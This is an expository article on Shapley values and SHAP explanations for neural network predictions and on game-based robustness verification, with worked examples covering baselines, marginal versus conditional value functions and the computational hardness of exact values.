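# Shapley Values for Features and Neurons, and Their Use in Game-Based Verification of Neural Networks

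## Coalition games, the Shapley value and robustness verification

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. It gives each player the average of what that player adds to the groups it could join. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s, and economists use it to study partnerships, markets and the sharing of costs. Machine-learning researchers also use it to score how much each input or neuron contributes to a neural network's output.

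Robustness verification developed separately. It studies how much an input must change before a network changes its answer, and it aims for a proof that covers every possible small change, whereas ordinary testing covers only the changes testers try. One approach, game-based verification, treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses a part of the input and the other alters it.

A game-based verifier needs some way to divide an input into parts, and contribution scores offer one. Verification can in turn check whether the parts with high scores are the parts that can change a decision. But the literatures on Shapley values and game-based verification use the words "game", "player", "value" and "cooperative" in different senses.

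### Players, coalitions and payoffs

A coalition game consists of a finite set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$, which assigns a number $v(S)$ to every subset, or coalition, $S$ of the players, with $v(\emptyset)=0$. It does not specify moves or an order of play. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) takes $v(S)$ to be the amount that the members of $S$ can be sure of winning whatever the other players do.

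Dividing a coalition's payoff is difficult because it rarely equals the sum of what its members earn alone. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives a small game in which three players earn 7, 11 and 14 alone, 32 in all, but only 25 together, which is too little to pay each player their solo earnings. What a player adds also depends on who is already in the coalition. Player 1 adds 7 when no one else is present, but only 2 when joining players 2 and 3, who earn 23 without player 1. This change in payoff, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, is player $i$'s marginal contribution to the coalition $S$.

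Shapley's answer was to average the marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players could arrive. Let the players enter a room one at a time, with every order equally likely, and pay each one whatever the total rises by at the moment of entry. If $P_i^{\pi}$ stands for the players who come before $i$ in order $\pi$, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right].$$

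In the three-player example the result is 5.33, 8.33 and 11.33, which add up to 25.

Many orders put the same people ahead of player $i$, and it saves work to group them. Exactly $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ orders begin with the members of $S$, in some sequence, followed at once by $i$. So the same number can also be written as a sum over coalitions, the form that Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, use in their lecture slides:

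$$\phi_i=\sum_{S:\,i\notin S}q_S\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right],\qquad q_S=\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}.$$

The weights $q_S$ for each coalition size sum to $1/n$. With ten players, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, while the 126 coalitions of four that player $i$ could join split a weight of 1/10 equally. A player's contribution to a single very small or very large coalition therefore counts for much more than its contribution to a single medium-sized one.

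### The glove game by hand

A standard example is a market for gloves. Players 1 and 2 each hold a right glove, and player 3 holds a left glove. A pair is worth 1 and a single glove is worth nothing, so a coalition earns 1 if it contains player 3 and at least one of the others, and 0 otherwise. The three players can arrive in six orders, and in each order exactly one arrival completes a pair.

| Order of arrival | Player 1 (right) adds | Player 2 (right) adds | Player 3 (left) adds |
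|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The subset form gives the same figures. Player 1 can join nobody, player 2, player 3, or both, and these four coalitions have weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Player 1 adds something only when it joins player 3 alone, so its Shapley value is 1/6.

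Two simpler scores do worse here. The first is what each player earns alone, which is 0 for everyone. The second is what the full group would lose if the player left, which is 1 for player 3 and 0 for the other two, because either right glove can replace the other. This gives the right gloves no credit, even though the group needs one of them to have a pair to sell. The Shapley value credits them because it also counts the cases in which the player with the other right glove has not yet arrived.

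It does so at a price. Shapley's 1967 paper tabulates the game for larger markets, and against a single left glove the value of each right glove falls from 0.167 with two of them on offer to 0.083 with three and 0.014 with eight. Every one of those gloves does what it did before. A low Shapley value can therefore mean that a player matters little, or that it has many duplicates, and the number by itself does not distinguish the two. (In a competitive market, Shapley noted, the price of the glove in oversupply would drop all the way to zero, so his rule is kind to the crowded side by comparison.)

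### Why this average and not another

Averaging over orders is one of several natural ideas. The argument for choosing the Shapley value is a theorem in Shapley (1953), *A value for n-person games*, which shows that it is the only rule satisfying a few simple conditions, or axioms. Modern accounts usually list four axioms.

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to $v(N)$, the payoff of the whole group.
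- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives 0.
- Additivity: if two games with the same players are merged by adding their payoffs, each player's value in the merged game is the sum of its values in the two.

Shapley originally used only three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists in its entry *Shapley value*. One of them combines efficiency and null player. It requires that the values of the players in any group containing everyone who makes a difference add up to what that group earns.

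The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the null player axiom. To prove this, take a game that pays an amount $a$ to any coalition that includes everyone in some group $T$, and 0 to all other coalitions. Players outside $T$ are null players and get 0. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency each share is $a/|T|$. Every coalition game is a sum of such games, one for each nonempty group $T$, where the amount for $T$ is $v(T)$ minus the amounts assigned to the smaller groups inside it. Additivity then fixes each player's total as the sum of their shares in these games.

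In the glove game, players 1 and 3 together produce 1, and so do players 2 and 3. The two pairs add up to 2, but all three players together earn only 1, so the group of three gets a correction of −1. Player 3 receives half of each pair's value and a third of the correction, or 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. Players 1 and 2 receive 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each.

The theorem's importance depends on whether one accepts its axioms. Efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition are easy to accept. Rozemberczki and colleagues translate them for a game whose players are a model's input features and whose payoff is how well a model trained on those features fits the data. Efficiency then means that the scores add up to the total fit, symmetry that features that always help equally score equally, and the null-player condition that a feature that never improves the fit scores zero. Additivity is harder to defend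 as a matter of fairness. In their setting it means that scores computed on two datasets can be added together, which is convenient but doesn't justify the axiom.

Without additivity, the remaining axioms allow other rules. For instance, one could split the 25 in the earlier example in proportion to solo earnings. That rule is efficient, treats equals equally and pays null players nothing, and it gives 5.47, 8.59 and 10.94, which are close to the Shapley values. But it is not additive, and it is undefined for the glove game, where every player's solo earnings are zero.

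The theorem also takes the value function as given. Shapley's 1953 paper lists among its inherited assumptions that players can transfer utility to one another and that the numbers $v(S)$ adequately describe the game. If those numbers measure the wrong quantity, the Shapley values still satisfy the axioms, but they fairly divide that quantity rather than the intended one.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

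Verification starts from a trained network and one input. For an image classifier, the input $x$ is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled between 0 and 1. The network computes a confidence $f_c(x)$ for every class $c$ and picks the class with the highest confidence.

An adversarial example is an input that is close to a correctly classified one but that the network puts in a different class. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a hard-to-see change to the input changes a traffic sign network's classification from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight".

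"Close" needs a measure, and three are common. Write $\delta_i$ for the change in the $i$-th number of the input.

- The $L_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute changes, $\sum_i|\delta_i|$.
- The $L_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$.
- The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest single change, $\max_i|\delta_i|$.

The $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances can rank the same perturbations quite differently. Changing three pixels of a small greyscale image by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 gives an $L_1$ distance of 0.5, an $L_2$ distance of 0.3 and an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.2. Changing all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by 0.01 gives almost the same $L_2$ distance, 0.28, but a much larger $L_1$ distance, 7.84, and a much smaller $L_\infty$ distance, 0.01. A claim that a network is safe "within 0.1" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the distance. The traffic-sign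 change has an $L_2$ distance of 0.88.

The formal definition of an adversarial example includes a limit $d$ on the distance and assumes that the right answer stays the same within that distance. It does not refer to what a person would see. If $d$ is so large that a handwritten 3 can turn into a real 8, a change of class is no longer a mistake.

### The maximum safe radius and its two bounds

The maximum safe radius of an input is the distance to its nearest adversarial example:

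$$r^*(x)=\min\{\|x-x'\| : x' \text{ is an adversarial example for } x\}.$$

The network's answer cannot change at any smaller distance. Wu and colleagues mostly work with a targeted version, which counts only changes into one chosen class. The radius for changes into any wrong class is the smallest of these targeted radii. If no adversarial example exists within the limit $d$, they set the radius to a number just above $d$ to show only that the true distance is larger than $d$.

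Computing $r^*$ exactly is very hard for a network of realistic size, so in practice people bound it from above and below. Attacks provide the upper bound. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.88, the nearest one is at most 0.88 away, and running the network once on the altered input is enough to check the example. A better attack may find a closer example and lower the bound. A failed attack doesn't establish anything about $r^*$, since it may have missed an adversarial example.

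The lower bound requires a proof. If someone proves that every input within 0.3 of the original gets the same class, the nearest adversarial example is at least 0.3 away. This is much more work than finding an adversarial example, because the proof must cover infinitely many inputs. Together, the two results would place the radius between 0.3 and 0.88. The gap may be wide because the attack is poor or because the proof is too cautious, and its width does not show which.

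### How a Lipschitz constant turns one input into many

A proof about infinitely many inputs needs some guarantee that the network does not jump about between the ones that somebody has checked. A Lipschitz constant supplies it. This is an upper limit on how fast an output can change per unit change of the input. In symbols, $L_c$ is a Lipschitz constant for class $c$ if, for every two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

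$$|f_c(x')-f_c(x)|\le L_c\,\|x'-x\|.$$

Wu and colleagues note that the usual building blocks of image classifiers all satisfy such a condition, including those that are not differentiable. The constant depends on the distance measure, so a constant for $L_2$ does not carry over unchanged to $L_\infty$.

A lower bound on the safe radius follows in a few lines. Let $c$ be the network's answer at $x$, let $c'$ be a rival class, and let $g=f_c(x)-f_{c'}(x)$ be the margin between them. A move of length $r$ can lower the confidence in $c$ by at most $L_c r$ and raise the confidence in $c'$ by at most $L_{c'}r$. The rival cannot overtake as long as $(L_c+L_{c'})\,r<g$, that is, as long as

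$$r<\frac{g}{L_c+L_{c'}}.$$

The safe distance is the smallest result of this calculation across all rivals. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the margin is 0.8, and if both constants are 2, the input is safe out to a distance of 0.2. Wu and colleagues use the same inequality to decide how closely to space the inputs they check.

A tight Lipschitz constant is difficult to find, and a loose one weakens the guarantee. Any number larger than a valid constant is also valid, but if the best constants one can prove in the example are 20 instead of 2, the guaranteed radius shrinks to 0.02, which is still correct but of little use. The constant must also hold for every possible input, including images that look like static, so the steepest point anywhere determines the constant even if the network is nearly flat around the image in question.

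### Two meanings of "cooperative game"

In economics, a cooperative game is a coalition game: a payoff for every coalition, and then the problem of how to divide the total.

Wu and colleagues use "cooperative" in a different sense. Their verification game has two players who take turns. Player I picks a group of input dimensions, called a feature, and Player II changes values inside it, until the network's answer changes or the input has moved too far. Player II always wants an adversarial example as close as possible to the original input. If Player I wants that too, the players are called cooperative, and the result of best play approximates the maximum safe radius. If Player I tries to prevent it, they are called competitive, and the result instead measures feature robustness. "Cooperative" here describes only Player I's aim, and the game has no coalition payoffs to divide.

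The other shared words also change meaning. In a coalition game used to explain a prediction, the features are the players, but in the verification game they are the choices available to Player I. The "value of the game" in the title of Shapley's 1967 paper is a list of numbers, one for each player, whereas the value of a verification game is a single distance.

Solving a cooperative verification game does not by itself give a Shapley value. Wu and colleagues mention the Shapley value as a tool other researchers use to explain a network's decisions, but their own method searches through sequences of moves. Computing Shapley values for a network requires building a coalition game first, as in SHAP, a family of methods for scoring the input features behind a single prediction. Building this game means deciding what value to assign to a group of features when the rest are absent, even though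 the network was built to receive all of them at once.

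## Turning a prediction into a coalition game

Computing Shapley values for a prediction requires choosing the players, each coalition's payoff, and what the network receives in place of an absent feature. These choices determine what the scores mean and can change how the features rank.

A network with three inputs is small enough to show this by hand:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+0.5\,x_3.$$

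ReLU, a standard neural network function, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the prediction is "positive" when $f(x)$ is at least 0.75. The prediction to explain is the one at $(1,1,1)$, where $f$ is 1.5. The first term stays at zero until $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to more than 1, so these two features contribute only together. The third feature adds half its value regardless of the other two.

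### Choosing the players

Rozemberczki and colleagues list many things that machine-learning researchers have treated as players, including training examples, the models in an ensemble and the owners of separate datasets. For a single prediction, the players are usually parts of the input, such as the columns of a table, the words of a text or the pixels of an image. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels and so $2^{784}$ coalitions, which is one reason to use superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that enter and leave a coalition together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that LIME, an earlier explanation method, keeps the pixels of a patch that is present and replaces an absent patch with an average of the pixels near it.

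Grouping players can change their total credit as well as the amount of computation. In the glove game, the two right gloves receive 1/6 each as separate players, or 1/3 together. If they become one player, that player and the left glove each receive 1/2. A superpixel's Shapley value is therefore not, in general, the sum of its pixels' values, and a coarser division of an image can move credit from one region to another.

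### Choosing the payoff

For a classifier, the payoff can be the score of a class, its probability, the margin between two classes, or the decision, counted as 1 if the class wins and 0 if it doesn't. By additivity, a feature's Shapley value for the margin is its value for one class score minus its value for the other. The usual conversion from scores to probabilities depends only on the differences between scores, so a feature that raises every class's score by the same amount has a positive Shapley value for each score but a value of zero for every probability. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the class probability as the payoff, while many other papers use the score, so two sets of published values for the same classifier may not be comparable.

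The choice of payoff also determines what the scores measure. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) imagine a self-driving vehicle that follows road signs and reaches a junction where the left and right routes to its destination are equally long. The sign strongly influences the probability that the vehicle turns right but has no effect on the distance it travels. Beechey and colleagues criticize earlier work on such systems for often leaving unclear which of these it was explaining.

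Many networks have several outputs, and people normally compute a separate list of Shapley values for each. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that the axioms require this. If payoffs are lists of numbers, and efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the null-player condition hold for the whole list, then a feature's credit for one output can depend only on that output. The uniqueness proof for ordinary games carries over, except that it now divides lists, rather than single numbers, into equal shares. This division moves no credit between entries.

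A classifier with ten classes thus has ten sets of scores. Someone who wants to know which pixels mattered to the classification as a whole must either reduce the ten outputs to one number or give up an axiom. Biccari and colleagues mention dropping additivity or requiring efficiency only for some weighted total of the outputs.

### From retraining to SHAP

The third choice has caused most of the argument, because a network's behaviour on complete inputs does not determine it. Beechey and colleagues compare two vehicles that behave identically on complete signs, turning right when they see both the direction and the distance. If only the distance is visible, vehicle A picks a turn at random and vehicle B still turns right. For the probability of turning right, the direction scores 0.5 and the distance 0 in vehicle A, while each scores 0.25 in vehicle B.

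One way to find out what a model does without a feature is to train another model without it. Statisticians had long done something similar to divide the overall fit of a linear regression among its predictors. In 2009 Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Šikonja applied the idea to single predictions, retraining the model on every possible subset of features. This gives "absent" a clear meaning, but it requires training $2^n$ models for $n$ features, and only the model trained on all the features is used for prediction.

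Štrumbelj and Kononenko's later version, published in 2014, kept the original model and averaged its output over the absent features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) says this version assumed that the features were independent and spread evenly over their ranges. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for Shapley explanations, credits the pair with proposing the framework and dates it to 2010. In 2016, Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick arrived at a similar method, which they called quantitative input influence. They described it as an intervention that holds some inputs at their actual values and replaces each of the others with a random draw from that input's own distribution, which removes any correlation between them.

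Lundberg and Lee brought these and several other methods together in 2017 and called the result SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation, the model's average output among inputs that share the values of the features present. Since this average is hard to compute, they offered two simplifications. Write $X$ for a random input from the data, $\bar S$ for the absent features, and $(x_S;X_{\bar S})$ for an input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $X$. Then

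$$E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]\;\approx\;E[f(x_S;X_{\bar S})]\;\approx\;f(x_S;E[X_{\bar S}]).$$

The first step is exact if the features are independent, and the second is exact if the model is linear. Lundberg and Lee treated the second and third expressions as approximations of the first. Later writers treated the three as competing definitions of a missing feature, known as the conditional, marginal and baseline definitions.

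Lundberg and Lee also argued that SHAP values are the only additive scores with three properties. Local accuracy means the scores, plus a constant for the output when no features are known, add up to the prediction. Missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, that feature's score cannot fall.

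This argument has two limits. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the three properties do not replace symmetry, although Lundberg and Lee had claimed they do. Adding the features in a fixed order and crediting each with the change it makes satisfies all three properties, yet for the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ this method can give all the credit to the last feature. More importantly, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, the theorem, like Shapley's own, leaves the choice of value function open, so it cannot be a reason to prefer one definition of a feature's absence to another.

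### A fixed baseline

The simplest approach is to choose one reference input $b$, the baseline, and take absent features from it:

$$v(S)=f(x_S;b_{\bar S}).$$

The payoff of the empty coalition is now $f(b)$, which may not be zero. Subtracting it from every payoff restores the convention $v(\emptyset)=0$ and leaves the marginal contributions unchanged. The Shapley values then add up to $f(x)-f(b)$.

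For the small network at $(1,1,1)$, two baselines give these payoffs before the subtraction:

| Features present | Input, baseline 0 | Output | Input, baseline 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| $x_1$ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| $x_3$ | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1, 0.5) | 1.25 |
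| $x_1,x_3$ | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 0.5, 1) | 1 |
| $x_2,x_3$ | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 1, 1) | 1 |
| All | (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 |

With the all-zero baseline, $x_1$ adds 1 if $x_2$ is already present and 0 otherwise. Since $x_2$ comes before $x_1$ in half of the orders, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.5, and the same goes for $x_2$. The third feature always adds 0.5, so all three features have the same Shapley value.

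With a baseline of 0.5 for every feature, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each add 0.5 to every coalition they join, so their Shapley values remain 0.5. The third feature, $x_3$, now starts at 0.5 and adds only 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0.25. It has dropped from joint first to last, although neither the network nor the prediction has changed.

If the payoff is the decision, both baselines give Shapley values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This is worrying because the underlying rules are very different. With the zero baseline, a coalition gets a positive answer only if it contains both $x_1$ and $x_2$, whereas with the 0.5 baseline either one is enough. The third feature loses the credit it had when the payoff was the output. That earlier credit is a small instance of a wider problem. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature that is irrelevant to a decision can have a non-zero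 score.

Sundararajan and Najmi favour baselines, and prove that the baseline method, which they call Baseline Shapley, is the only one that satisfies a longer list of axioms under some technical conditions. One axiom requires that a feature's score not depend on its units, so a temperature gets the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit. These axioms concern the model $f$ itself, whereas the classical ones concern only the coalition game built from it.

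Choosing a baseline also lets the user choose what to compare the input with. For a rejected loan application, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then score zero, so the explanation covers only features the applicant could change.

The same property is a problem when there is no obvious comparison. A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, so with an all-black baseline no black pixel can receive credit, even where a dark gap distinguishes one digit from another. The intermediate inputs also mix black pixels with pixels from the real image, and may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

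### Averages over the data

The marginal value function avoids committing to a single baseline. It fills in the absent features from many real inputs and averages the outputs:

$$v(S)=E[f(x_S;X_{\bar S})].$$

"Marginal" here refers to the distribution of the absent features on their own, not to marginal contributions. Computing Shapley values with each row of a dataset as the baseline and then averaging them gives the same answer. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026), which computes guaranteed bounds on Shapley values, uses this value function.

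This definition still leaves open how to fill in the absent features. One can take them all from a single row of the data, which keeps their correlations with one another, or draw each separately, as Datta, Sen and Zick do. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the choice matters, using a model that multiplies two features. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. The average output is 0.5 over whole rows but 0.25 over separate draws. The scores at $(1,1)$ add up to the output there, which is 1, minus this average, so they total 0.5 with whole rows and 0.75 with separate draws.

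Both variants ignore how the absent features depend on those present, so they produce impossible inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a table whose third column is the product of the first two. If the first two keep their actual values and the third is drawn from other rows, it will almost never equal their product. Training on real rows teaches the model little about such inputs, but its outputs on them still count toward the scores.

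Someone can exploit this to make a discriminatory model look fair. Kumar and colleagues cite an example by Slack and others, in which the model discriminates on real inputs but behaves differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP, a popular estimator, feeds it. Conditional values offer some protection. Biccari and colleagues show that if two models' outputs never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on inputs from the data, their conditional Shapley values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. Marginal values cannot have this guarantee, because they also depend on the models' outputs for other inputs.

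### Averages that respect correlations

The conditional value function is the one in Lundberg and Lee's definition:

$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S].$$

The conditional value function averages the output only over inputs that agree with $x$ on the features present, so every input in the average could occur. If all features are independent, it equals the marginal value function.

To see the difference, suppose that in the small network's data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and $x_3$ always equals $x_1$. The rounded Shapley values at $(1,1,1)$ are then as follows.

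| Absent features become | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Draws from the data (marginal) | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.25 | 1.083 |
| Draws given the features present (conditional) | 0.319 | 0.444 | 0.319 | 1.083 |

The marginal values differ from those for the 0.5 baseline, even though 0.5 is every feature's average, because a non-linear network's average output is not its output at the average input. In the conditional row, learning that $x_3$ is 1 also reveals that $x_1$ is 1. The two copies therefore split their credit equally, and $x_2$ has the largest value.

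Computing conditional values for $d$ features requires the network and up to $2^d$ conditional distributions, usually all unknown. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the obvious estimate, averaging over the training examples that match $x$ on the features present, fails for continuous data. If no other example shares any of the exact values in $x$, then adding the first feature in any order leaves $x$ as the only match, so that feature gets all the credit. Averaging over orders therefore gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model.

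They tested this on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, using a linear model that ignored seven of them. The ignored features received non-zero scores, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Counting near matches as matches helped, but the scores then depended on how close a match had to be. Better estimators model the relations between features explicitly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tables to estimate the missing distributions. Errors in such a model of the data carry over into the explanation of the network.

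Duplicating a feature can change the Shapley values of the others, a problem that no estimator can fix. Kumar and colleagues take a model with features $A$ and $B$ and add a column $C$ that always equals $B$. Suppose the payoff is 1 when the values of $A$ and $B$ are both known and 0 otherwise. With only $A$ and $B$ as players, each receives 1/2. Adding $C$ as a third player produces the glove game, in which $A$ receives 2/3 and $B$ and $C$ receive 1/6 each. If $B$ is a sensitive attribute such as race and $C$ is an innocuous stand-in, two fairness audits of effectively the same model would produce different figures because only one included $C$.

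Frye and colleagues respond by using causal knowledge to average only over orders in which causes arrive before their effects. If $B$ causes $C$, then $C$ always arrives after $B$, adds nothing and scores 0. The extra column $C$ can still shift credit between $A$ and $B$. Three orders remain, and $A$ completes the payoff in two of them and $B$ in one, so equal weights give $A$ 2/3 and $B$ 1/3. The scores return to 1/2 each only if the weights make $A$ as likely to arrive before $B$ as after it. The method also gives up the symmetry axiom, and Kumar and colleagues object that the scores depend heavily on what the user believes about the causes.

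### Credit for features the network ignores

Marginal and conditional Shapley values disagree most sharply about features that a model does not use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where the two features always match and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At $(1,1)$ the output is 0.5 above average. Marginal values give all of that to $x_1$, while conditional values give 0.25 to each feature, because knowing either one determines the output.

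This is consistent with the null-player axiom, which concerns the coalition game rather than the network. In the conditional game, $x_2$ is not a null player, because adding it to the empty coalition raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. People want a guarantee that a feature the network ignores gets no credit, but the axiom provides it only if the value function makes such a feature a null player in the game.

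Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional definition is wrong. They distinguish a real-world feature from the number given to the algorithm as input. Changing that number leaves the other inputs unchanged, so the others should be averaged over their marginal distribution. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's simplification corrects a mistake in their definition. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop others from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately.

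Defenders of conditional values answer that giving credit to an unused feature can be useful. Kumar and colleagues cite redlining, in which a lender's model uses a stand-in for an attribute it does not take as an input. An auditor may well want that attribute to receive credit. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reports the criticism that baseline and marginal methods put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites arguments that only the conditional approach is consistent with the axioms of probability.

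The two sides are largely answering different questions. Marginal values describe how the output changes when someone changes the network's input, while conditional values describe what can be inferred about the output from a feature's value. Marginal values fit robustness verification better, because the adversary in a verification game changes the input directly and need not preserve the correlations in the data. However, they average over typical replacements, so they don't measure the effect of the worst replacement, which is the one an adversary looks for.

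Some objections apply to both kinds of average. Sundararajan and Najmi take the model $x_1+x_2$ with independent features that are each 1 or 2, where $x_1$ is 2 with probability $p$ and $x_2$ is 2 with probability $q$. At $(2,2)$ the scores are $1-p$ and $1-q$, which can differ even though swapping the inputs never changes the model's output. They count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value should get more credit because it accounts for more of the departure from the average. This seems right, since the scores divide up that departure.

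Kumar and colleagues give an example that is harder to answer. If a model multiplies $d$ independent features that each average zero, every coalition except the full one has a payoff of zero. Each feature therefore receives $1/d$ of the output, whatever its own value. Because the features are independent, marginal and conditional values give the same result.

Researchers have not settled on a standard value function. In 2026 Boetius and colleagues called the marginal value function standard, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* called the conditional one standard. Terminology also varies. Kumar and colleagues use "interventional" for what others call marginal, but in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* an interventional baseline draws the absent features according to the causal structure of the data, so fixing one feature can change another. Two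 tables of "SHAP values" for the same prediction can therefore differ even when both are correct.

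## Estimating Shapley values and proving bounds on them

The choice of players, payoff and replacement for absent features fixes every Shapley value. Computing these values is difficult because each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. The small three-input network has 8 coalitions, while an image cut into 64 patches has $2^{64}$, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$. A computer that ran the network a billion times a second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

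People usually estimate the average from a small sample of coalitions. A newer, slower alternative is to prove bounds that cover huge numbers of coalitions at once.

### Why exact values are hard to compute

Shapley values can be easy to compute even when there are many coalitions. For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i-E[X_i])$, the feature's weight times its difference from its average. For a neural network with just as many coalitions, even the average output is hard to compute.

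Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that if the features are independent, computing a model's Shapley values is as hard as computing its average output, up to a polynomial factor. One direction follows directly from efficiency. The Shapley values add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from $f(x)$ gives the average.

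The other direction uses a polynomial. Suppose every feature is 0 or 1, the input to explain is all ones, and feature $j$ equals 1 with probability $p_j$. Let $v_k$ be the sum of the payoffs of all coalitions of size $k$. If one replaces each $p_j$ with $(p_j+z)/(1+z)$ for some positive $z$, the model's new average output times $(1+z)^n$ equals

$$v_0+v_1z+v_2z^2+\dots+v_nz^n.$$

Computing this for $n+1$ values of $z$ gives enough equations to solve for every $v_k$. For the model $x_1x_2$ with two fair-coin features, the polynomial is $0.25+z+z^2$ because the empty coalition has a payoff of 0.25, the two single-feature coalitions have 0.5 each, and the full coalition has 1. Repeating the calculation with feature $i$ fixed at 1 and then at 0 gives all the sums needed for its Shapley value.

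Averages can be hard to compute because computing one can amount to counting. If a network answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, its average over all $2^n$ binary inputs is the number of yes inputs divided by $2^n$. Such counting problems belong to a class called #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the counterpart of NP, whose problems ask only whether a solution exists. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would also solve every problem in #P quickly. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing SHAP values exactly is #P-hard for networks with sigmoid activations, which are smooth S-shaped functions, and even for logistic regression, which passes a single linear score through a sigmoid.

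The difficulty also depends on how one defines absence. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the definitions for several kinds of model. For a decision tree with a finite dataset as the distribution, baseline and marginal values can be computed in polynomial time, while computing conditional values is NP-hard. For neural networks, the problem is hard even with a single baseline. Some researchers have therefore tried to design architectures for which SHAP is efficient, and *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) cites their work.

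These worst-case results make it very unlikely that any method is fast for every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy.

### Sampling orders of arrival

The most direct way to estimate Shapley values, which follows the definition, is to draw a random order of the features, start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one by one, and record how much the output changes at each step. Each order gives one marginal contribution per feature and takes about $n$ runs of the network. Averaging over many orders gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is not systematically too high or too low.

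In the small network with the all-zero baseline, feature 1 adds 0 or 1 with equal chance, so a single contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5. With $m$ orders, the standard error, or typical size of the error in the average, is

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

This is 0.05 for 100 orders and 0.005 for 10,000, so each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many orders. The number of features does not appear in the formula, though it affects how many times the network must run for each order and can affect how much the contributions vary. For 64 patches, 10,000 orders take about 640,000 runs of the network, compared with $2^{64}$ for the exact calculation.

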